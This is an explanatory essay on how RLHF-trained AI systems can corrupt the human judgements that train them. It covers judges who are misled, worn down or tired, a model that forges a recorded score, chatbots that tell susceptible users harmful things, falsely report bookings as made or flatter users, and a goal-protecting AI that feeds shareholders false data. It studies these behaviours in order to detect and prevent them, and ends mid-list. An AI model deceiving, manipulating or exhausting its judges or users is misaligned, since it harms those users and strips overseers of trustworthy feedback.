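# How an AI could corrupt the human judgements that train it, and whether a tampering penalty would stop it

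## Human judgement as a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's opinions of their outputs. Developers use it when people can recognise a good result, such as a considerate reply to a nervous student or a fair summary of a long document, but nobody can write down a rule for one. Judges, the people whose evaluations go into training, score or rank a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more of what they rated highly. Their scores, rankings and approvals together form the oversight signal.

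RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but human opinion is now only one of several training signals. Programs can check some answers automatically, such as code that must pass a set of tests. AI judges (models that evaluate other models' answers) have become a standard substitute for people, partly because they are cheaper. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a human comparison costs about a dollar or more and one from an AI judge costs under a cent. But Lambert also finds that AI feedback has not replaced human data, which companies still treat as a technical advantage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the jobs of workers the company engages through outside platforms.

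A model whose answers flatter, alarm or tire its human judges may get higher scores without doing better work. Training will then favour answers that affect judges in these ways.

### From a judgement to a change in the model

Training starts from a base model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word and may continue a question instead of answering it. Developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers until it responds like an assistant. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human judge picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices across many prompts and judges.

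Nobody can read every answer that a model writes during training, so developers usually fit a reward model: a second model that learns from the judges' choices to predict the score a judge would give. The usual version gives each answer a number r and assumes that only the difference between two numbers matters:

P(judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the reward model gives two answers equal numbers, it predicts a 50% chance that the judge will choose either one. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the judge's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model gave the chosen answer a lead of 1, and 1.31 if it gave that lead to the rejected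 answer.

In the last stage the model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting far from the model they started with, since without it a model can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. Lambert derives where this process would end if it ran perfectly:

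new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. If two answers were equally likely at the start and one scores 0.2 higher, then with β at 0.1 the higher-scoring answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. The boost is the same whether the answer scored well because it was correct or because it flattered the judge.

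Some methods skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation. These methods also learn only from which answer the judge picked.

### Influence without intention

This loop doesn't require a model to want a higher score or know that judges exist. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotic hand whose developers wanted it to grasp an object. The judges saw only flat images of its attempts, and the hand learned to move in front of the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The judges couldn't distinguish this from a real grasp, so they approved both, and blocking the view was presumably easier to find.

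In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that had been trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. The ratings were probably only part of the cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it. The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

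Because intention is hard to establish in a machine, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defined deception by its effects. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) write that a system deceives a person when the person responds as if something untrue were true and the system benefits from the response, for instance through a higher reward. A falsehood that does not benefit the system is just an error. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) remark that "competence often precedes comprehension", and leave open whether a system needs advanced causal reasoning to exploit its reward process.

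How directly a model can influence its judges depends on when developers collect the judgements. If they collect all the comparisons first and then train against a fixed reward model, no human sees the answers the model writes during training, so those answers cannot influence anyone. The model can still learn to produce whatever charmed or fooled the judges earlier, because the reward model has learned from their reactions. In practice, as Casper and colleagues note, developers repeat the cycle, with people judging the updated model's answers in each round.

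### The flood panel

Consider a town that asks a model for flood-defence plans. A panel of residents deliberates on each plan for a month. They read it, put questions to the model, walk along the river, argue among themselves and finally give the plan a score from 0 to 1. Developers then train the model on the scores. Write the score as

J(plan, state of the panel)

The panel's state is everything about the residents that affects their verdict, including what they believe about the river, what they most want to protect, how carefully they have reasoned, and who still speaks up at meetings. The same people can score the same plan differently when that state changes, so the model can raise J either by offering a better plan or by doing something that changes the panel.

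Suppose that a plan for higher embankments would earn 0.6 after a month in which nobody interfered with the residents. A better plan, which stores floodwater upstream, would earn 0.7 from them in that same state. Now suppose that the model's messages over the month wear down the residents who doubt the embankments, and that the panel as it then stands gives the embankments 0.9:

| Plan | State of the panel | J |
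|---|---|---|
| Embankments | undisturbed | 0.6 |
| Upstream storage | undisturbed | 0.7 |
| Embankments | doubters worn down | 0.9 |

Training uses only the last column, where wearing down the doubters scores 0.9 and proposing the better plan scores 0.7. If these scores go directly into the formula above, with β = 0.1, and the two options start out equally likely, the gap of 0.2 makes wearing down the doubters about 7.4 times as likely as proposing the better plan.

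The residents meet for a month to learn, and a model that explains well how the river behaves ought to change their minds. A change in the panel's state is a problem only if it means the score no longer reflects the panel's own considered view, and it is hard to say exactly which changes do that.

### Four ways for a score to go wrong

A resident misreads a table and believes that a wall will hold back a once-in-200-years flood, when the table gives the figure as once in 20. This is an honest mistake that the model did nothing to cause. Over many judgements, such mistakes partly cancel out if they are scattered, but not if they run in one direction. Mistakes in one direction can also be large. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. If judges repeatedly overlook the same kind of flaw, training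 does not penalise it, and rewards it if it makes an answer look better.

A model misleads its judges when it gives them a false picture of the work but leaves their standards and reasoning unchanged. For example, it might submit a map that omits the district its plan would flood. The residents reason well from the map they are given, and they would rate the plan lower by their own standards if they saw a correct one. The robotic hand is another example.

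The model can tamper with the panel's deliberation even when every map is accurate. In private messages over the month, it tells each doubter that the neighbours find them obstructive, until the doubters stop coming to meetings. Kenton and colleagues list three ways a system can manipulate someone: it bypasses their rational deliberation, it induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or it pressures them by attaching bad consequences to refusal. They call it feedback tampering when a system does this to get more positive feedback. Accurate maps would not correct the panel's verdict here, because the people who might have used them to argue against the plan no longer attend.

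Finally, the model can alter the recorded score. The panel settles on 0.6, and the model, which has access to the town's spreadsheet, enters 0.9. No resident has changed their mind, so asking the panel again would expose the discrepancy. This is also tampering, though it affects only the record.

Everitt and colleagues use a different scheme, which divides tampering into interference with whatever computes the reward and interference with the information it receives. The false map would count as tampering under this scheme. They exclude what they call gaming, where a system gets an unintended reward without interfering with the reward process. For example, if every panel member lived on the north bank and cared little about the south, a plan that sent the water south could score well with an accurate map and an undisturbed panel. The fault would lie in the choice of judges, so restricting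 how the model behaves towards them would not fix it.

### The tampering problem

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) states the general problem. Its premise is that "any feedback mechanism will be influenceable", meaning that the actions the feedback is supposed to assess can also affect how people give it. The paper defines the tampering problem as how to design agents that pursue a given objective even when they can influence the feedback. It also introduces a simulator in which agents collect apples and the reward is a number stored in the positions of blocks that the agents can push.

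The main example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. Suppose it steers the user towards addictive games. The user's wishes become easier to predict and therefore to satisfy, so the ratings go up, even though the user might not have agreed to this at the outset.

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward a system receives is the true one. Kumar and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model the true feedback D passes through a corruption function c before it reaches the system:

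observed feedback = c(state of the world, query, D)

The query is whatever the system asked for feedback on. The state of the world includes the user's mental state, which the system's actions help to determine. In the flood example, D would be the 0.6 that the undisturbed panel would give, and the observed feedback would be 0.9. The notation treats wearing down the doubters and editing the spreadsheet the same way, which suits a general statement but hides a practical difference. An auditor can check a spreadsheet against the ballots, but for the assistant, the true reward is the user's satisfaction according to idealised preferences that predate any manipulation, which nobody can observe outside a simulator.

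Engineers can sometimes keep the feedback out of the AI's reach. A video game can compute its score in code that the player's moves never touch, and a robotics laboratory can put the computer that calculates rewards in another room. Kumar and colleagues accept that such isolation can work, but they expect accidental tampering to be more likely when a task involves talking with the supervisor than when it involves moving inanimate objects. A month of questions and answers with a panel of residents is close to the worst case. Kumar and colleagues also admit that they have no principled way to distinguish a system that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep the feedback working properly. In the simulator, they can measure how far the feedback was corrupted and compare that with a baseline system.

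The first question is when training rewards a model more for changing its judges than for improving its work. The second is whether a penalty could remove that reward, for example by setting the score to zero whenever someone finds tampering in the panel's deliberation. Kumar and colleagues briefly considered penalties and wrote that success "depends on detecting all possible forms of tampering", which they thought was easier in their simulator than in the real world.

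## When changing the judges pays better than doing the work

The score J(plan, state of the panel) shows that influencing the panel can raise the score, but it leaves out time. Influence often lowers scores at first, because people dislike pressure, and raises them only later, if at all. Whether training rewards influence therefore depends on when people give their scores and on how many future scores the system takes into account.

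Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning. In a Markov decision process, a system repeatedly observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and the rule for rewards normally stays fixed. In their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the rewards come from a person, and the system's actions can change that person.

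At every step the person is in some "cognitive state", which corresponds to the state of the panel in J. In symbols:

- sₜ is the state of the world at step t, and aₜ is the system's action.
- θₜ is the person's cognitive state at that step.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of each new state of the world and of the person, given the old ones and the action.
- R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) is the score the person would give to that step if they were in cognitive state θ.
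- H, the horizon, is the number of steps over which the system adds up its rewards.

The score has its own θ because people can judge an action from a different state of mind than the one they are in when it happens. For example, someone sober at noon can judge the drinks they will want at midnight. So each step has several possible scores, and whoever designs the training decides, knowingly or not, which one counts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on this model, describes preference change as something the system controls, whereas a standard model would treat it as noise.

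Carroll and colleagues use θ for both beliefs and preferences because current methods of learning from feedback cannot separate them. A resident who has seen a false map and a resident worn down by private messages both give scores based on a changed θ. The model therefore covers misleading people as well as tampering with them, but it does not cover the forged spreadsheet, which does not change anyone's beliefs or preferences.

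### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Seeing them once turns him into a believer, and one step without them turns him back. The original Bob rates a step −100 if the system shows him conspiracy theories and +10 if it does nothing. Bob the believer rates a step +100 if the system shows him conspiracy theories and −100 if it does nothing.

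Suppose that each step counts at the score Bob gives it at the time. The first showing earns −100, because Bob is still himself when it happens. The remaining H − 1 showings each earn +100 from the believer. The totals are:

influence at every step: −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

do nothing: 10H

| Steps (H) | Influence at every step | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
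| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob gives a positive total once H exceeds 2, and from three steps onwards it also beats leaving him alone. A system that plans at least three steps ahead does best by converting him immediately and keeping him converted.

A larger fixed penalty would only postpone this result. If Bob hated the idea enough to score it −1,000 instead of −100, influence would still win from the thirteenth step. To rule it out at every horizon, Bob's penalty would have to grow with the number of steps. Carroll and colleagues object that this lets the original Bob set his score strategically to outvote the believer. The believer could raise his own scores in return, and the two would never settle. They also point out that adding the scores assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which philosophers dispute.

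I find it hard to say from the numbers alone that converting Bob is wrong, because they would also fit a personal trainer who persuades a tired client to exercise. Training adds up the scores whether or not the conversion is wrong, and here the total is higher if Bob is converted.

### Whose scores count

The rule in Bob's example is the real-time objective, which scores each step according to the person's cognitive state at that step:

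U(real-time) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks follow roughly this rule, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. The system's earlier actions have helped to shape that user, although the rule sounds respectful because it lets people judge each moment as they live through it.

An obvious repair is to use only the scores of the person as they were at the start. This is the initial-reward objective:

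U(initial) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

If the original Bob does all the scoring, constant influence earns −100H and doing nothing earns 10H, so the system doesn't influence him. Developers approximate this rule if they fit a reward model once to one person's judgements and then train against it without collecting more.

But Bob may already be a believer when he gives his scores. Constant influence then earns 100H, and the system keeps feeding him conspiracy theories. If he recovered, the best plan under this objective would be to convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Collecting new scores from time to time may not help, because Bob would give the same answers while he remained a believer. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its client wants while the client still endorses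 unhealthy patterns of thought. It would keep encouraging those patterns, even if the client would otherwise have come to question them.

A system that expects people to revise its goal may have a reason to prevent the revision. A post on the forum LessWrong imagines an AI that runs a company for shareholders who care only about profit. If they learned how much the company was contributing to global warming, they would also want it to cut emissions. An AI that plans to protect its present goal could gain by giving them false emissions data. This is worse than ignoring the shareholders' new wishes, because the AI interferes with how those wishes would have formed.

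The initial-reward objective also does not reliably stop a system from changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry. He then finds that he hates it and scores each further step −10, but those scores don't count because the objective uses only his initial reward function.

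Unlike the judges in all these cases, the flood panel gives a single score at the end of the month. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary RLHF for language models is also close to this arrangement, because judges compare answers after reading them. If the Bob who exists at the end scores every step, the −100 from the first showing disappears. Constant influence then scores 100H, which beats doing nothing even when H is 1. Similarly, the doubters' anger in the first week doesn't lower the model's score if they have stopped attending by the vote. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose scores count, and each has serious drawbacks.

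### How far ahead the system plans

We can say that a system influenced someone only if we know how they would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare the path a person's cognitive states take with the path they would have taken if the system had always done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every best plan under it changes that path, whether or not the change helps raise the score. This baseline is awkward for the flood panel, because the residents are there to question the model and the comparison is with a model that says nothing for a month.

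With this definition, Carroll and colleagues find that the horizon affects influence in several ways, which do not all point in the same direction.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. Wearing down the doubters takes weeks of messages, so a model whose training episodes end after a single reply can't practise it, although it can still flatter someone in that reply.

More steps also give the system time to recover its initial loss. The first showing scores 110 points less than leaving Bob alone, and each later one scores 90 more, so two later showings are enough. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for the real-time objective, in settings with two cognitive states and a change that cannot be undone. If the system can earn a clearly higher average score per step after the change than it ever could without it, influence becomes the best plan once the horizon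 is long enough. A larger initial loss only makes the required horizon longer.

But a longer horizon can also discourage influence that does damage later. Clickbait gets a higher score at first but leaves the user disillusioned, so a system that looks one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further ahead mostly chooses ordinary news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Even with a longer horizon, the best plan in Carroll and colleagues' example switches to clickbait at the final step, because losing the user's trust can no longer lower the score. A panel that disbands after its verdict also has a final step, so if the model damages the residents' trust just before they vote and they notice only afterwards, the damage doesn't affect the score.

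Training with short horizons can therefore be only a partial remedy.

### Tired judges

Bob changes his mind about what he wants to see. A judge who still wants the same things can also score differently when their attention runs out. Attention belongs in θ because it affects how people score what they read and because a system's outputs can use it up.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this happens to people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. An agent keeps asking for permission to continue, and its supervisor has to check plans, reasoning and actions that arrive faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests, people approve without looking closely, which is known as approval fatigue. In one study the paper reviews, experienced software developers took an agent's plan as a faithful guide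 to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Long use may also weaken the skill needed for checking. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described the "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Rest can restore attention but not expertise that someone has stopped practising.

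If developers then treat approvals as evidence of good work, a feedback loop can form. Tired supervisors approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Training on those approvals produces more such summaries and plans, which supervisors check less carefully.

A made-up example shows the size of the incentive. Suppose that a flood plan has a serious flaw, and that a resident scores it 0.2 if they notice the flaw and 0.8 if they don't. An alert resident notices it 80% of the time and a tired one 30% of the time. The expected scores are:

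alert: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

tired: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62

Tiring the resident nearly doubles the score without any change to the plan. A plan with no flaw would get 0.8 either way, assuming that residents do not see flaws that aren't there. A model that has not learned to write good plans therefore has the most to gain from tiring residents.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" in their position paper. They report no experiment that followed the whole loop through training, though the separate links have some support. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while the task is still running. That seems right for agents, but the argument is weaker for a judge who compares two short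 answers and can take a break between them.

Developers can at least measure the problem. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the supervisor catches. Another method is to watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Rotating people between tasks and enforcing breaks would also help, because neither depends on people noticing that they are tired.

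### How far AI can now move opinions

The model shows when a system would benefit from influencing its judges, if it could. Two large sets of experiments from 2026 bear on whether current systems can change people's minds enough to matter, and their results look very different.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In the main studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had voted on the topics and prepared for about eight hours on average. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a non-political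 chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters. AI also beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

AI was also better than canvassers at getting people to give money. In a separate study, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants' sense that a partner had made things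 up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot for 3,160 people to use for their own purposes. They gave people four weeks to get used to it, then randomly assigned them to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about it.

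Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly income by 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert argument had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36.

Much of the difference comes from exposure. The researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of the covert group still never saw basic income mentioned. Exposure doesn't explain all of the difference, because Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did receive the argument was only about 0.07 standard deviations. The covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

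### From survey participants to judges

The 1-point result offers little reassurance about judges. A chatbot user may never raise the subject a company wants to influence, but a judge is paid to read the answer and form an opinion of it, and the flood panel spends a whole month on the subject.

A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to the judge's position. Before the main study, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told to be either favourable or balanced about the subject. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. So when people had to engage with the subject, a slanted chatbot moved them several times further than eight weeks of passing remarks did, but less than half as far as the open conversation.

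Persuasion fades with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That matters a great deal for an election next year, but it does little to help a judge who enters a score straight after the conversation, because the full effect is already in the training data.

In the studies with debaters, AI moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points out of 100. If a panel's score moved by the same amount, the embankment plan would rise from 0.6 to about 0.74 and overtake upstream storage at 0.7. The debaters' 8.3 points would raise it only to 0.68. A model could argue equally well for upstream storage, though, and it would score highest by offering the better plan and arguing for it. A model will persuade instead of improving its plan when persuasion is easier to learn, or when, having found a persuasive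 style, it gains little more from a better plan.

There are good reasons to doubt that the effect would transfer in full. The participants gave opinions on policies, where there is often no correct answer. A judge may have a marking guide, a source document or a test to run, and may lose work for careless scoring. Residents on a panel can also correct one another. None of these experiments measured how much such safeguards help.

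The evidence on training people to resist persuasion is encouraging but thin. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that playing the part of a language model going through training lowered participants' overall odds of being persuaded by an AI. Knowledge of the subject may also help a little. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less, so AI kept most of its lead. The better-informed participants were still members of the public, and professional judges might do better than they did, though they might also do worse towards the end of a long shift.

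Velez and colleagues also took messages that users had sent to the covert chatbot, generated openly persuasive replies to them, and scored both sets of replies with a publicly available reward model. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training against that reward model would therefore tend to favour covert persuasion, even though open persuasion changes people's views more. Human judges might also give lower scores to a model that was obviously trying to persuade them.

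In all these persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI what to argue for and did not use the resulting opinions to train it. A model in training has no such instruction, but it gets many attempts and a score for each. Some models trained this way have learned to mislead their judges.

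## Experiments in which models influenced their own scores

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training, with no instruction to mislead, could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They chose two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all its tests (34 on average). The models were small, with about seven billion parameters.

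No people scored answers during training. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model against a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they used a rule that imitated the judges. A pilot study had shown that judges usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. The rule gave a reward of 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the set, and 0 otherwise. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

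After the RLHF training, thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten computing and electronics students judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

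| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while true correctness barely changed. With the general reward model, correctness fell by 1.8 points. With the task-specific reward model, judges got 58.5% of their verdicts wrong, while guessing would have got 50% wrong.

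Carelessness does not explain these errors. Judges of the reading task used the full three minutes both before and after training, and judges of the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, compared with 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the setup. The wrong answers had changed. In the reading task, they came with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the judges' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled judges far less often.

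### A dispute about the setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). In the reading task, the training program cut off each passage after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the passages averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models were not given any of the passage.

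A model in this position usually cannot work out the right answer, and the reward model cannot recognise it, so the main way to score higher is to make its argument sound better. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original setup, the trained models stuck to one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model and a more realistic setup, in which both models now received the full passage. They also added step-by-step reasoning and switched to a newer model that could read text of that length. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it.

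In a further run, they cut the passages again but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little. It can't fully explain the original decline in accuracy, although Chandna and colleagues say at one point that it does.

The critics re-ran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder version of the same flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. In an earlier version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* (2025), the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programming. That version also includes a reply from Wen's team, who argue that popular training software often cuts off long text and that many companies cannot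 afford to train on very long inputs. Wen's team say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate judges who have no time to check a long document.

The reply is more convincing about the judges than about the model. Judges often lack time to check a source, but a developer who wanted correct answers would not knowingly hide the source from the model too. The experiment is therefore most informative about training in which the model cannot find the right answer but judges still approve of a good argument. Current models can read whole books, so cut-off passages are now less likely to cause this, but a problem too hard for the model would have much the same effect.

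Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They add that this has already happened in commercial systems, through feedback from users rather than paid judges.

### Simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a chatbot trains on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which companies can collect for free. Other language models simulated the users and supplied the ratings, because repeated trials on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

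The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round it talked with many simulated users. The researchers took the conversations with the best and worst ratings, trained the chatbot to produce more like the best and fewer like the worst, and started again with the updated version. They did this in four settings:

| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
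|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish they already had | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip or a table | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To report a success, or to steer them away from booking |
| Deciding whether to do something risky | The conversation after they had done it and enjoyed it | To play down the risks, so that more of them did it |
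| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original chatbot behaved well in almost all conversations, except for some about risky decisions. The training method had no special way to search for new strategies and relied on random variation between answers. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

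In these first runs, every simulated user's ratings rewarded bad behaviour. That is plausible for bookings, because no user can see that the booking system has failed, but much less so for personal problems, where many people would value a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in that setting into a susceptible group and a group that rewarded good advice. Each conversation began with a short memory of the user's history, which contained hints about their character, such as whether they were gullible or independent.

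Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to give them harmful advice while behaving normally with everyone else. In one comparison, two users described the same outbursts of anger at work and at home. The chatbot encouraged the independent user to look for the causes, but told the gullible user that his staff and family were to blame.

The formula for ideal training in the first section helps explain why such a small group is enough. It applies to each prompt separately, and what the chatbot remembers about a user is part of the prompt. Harmful advice to a susceptible user raises the score on that prompt without lowering the scores on others. The size of the group therefore does not change the incentive, as long as training includes enough of these users and the chatbot can tell them from other users.

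Further runs, in which half of the users were susceptible, suggest that the hints need not be so obvious. The chatbot could also learn to use arbitrary traits, small differences in the first message, or what a user wrote later in the conversation, although in some of these runs it had more trouble telling the two groups apart.

A developer who looked only at averages would probably miss this behaviour. In the 2% case, the chatbot scored the same on public tests of flattery and toxicity as it had before training. Using AI judges to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

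Williams and colleagues also gave the trained models a private space to reason before answering. Some of the reasoning looked like deliberate strategy. More often, it had become a justification for whatever training had rewarded, which fits the idea that a model can influence its scores without planning to.

The main weakness is that researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users susceptible. The results show what happens when a model is trained on such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. The effect of longer horizons is also unclear. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two.

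Paid judges are harder to target than users because the model normally has no information about the person who will read its answer, so it can learn only what works on judges in general. The flood panel lacks this protection because the model talks with the residents for a month and can learn what each of them responds to.

### The GPT-4o update

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 went into a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Two days after the release, OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap before withdrawing the update.

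OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it. It later called its decision to release the model despite the testers' doubts "the wrong call" and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release. It also found that stored memories of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. This seems worth taking seriously because a memory also allowed the simulated chatbot to pick out susceptible users.

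OpenAI did not report a comparison with a version trained without the user ratings, so it is hard to say how much they contributed.

Other evidence suggests that real users do reward some harmful conversations. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, looked for conversations that could weaken people's control over their own beliefs and decisions, such as those in which the model confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to weaken their control. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, much rarer than the 2% in the simulations, although the 2% counts users rather than conversations.

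Reward models can also favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief about the answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average.

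They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward-model score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. On most of these questions, selecting for reward made answers more truthful.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief tends to prefer answers that agree with it. If they are right, ratings from a chatbot's users are a particularly risky source of reward, since the same person nearly always asks the question and rates the reply.

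### A model that tilts its own preference data

In all these cases, the judges or users reward the unwanted behaviour itself, even if only because they fail to recognise it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed that training can also strengthen a habit that judges do not favour, if the model's better answers happen to carry it. It works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. Its good answers have the habit and its poor ones lack it.
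2. Judges compare the answers and prefer the good ones.
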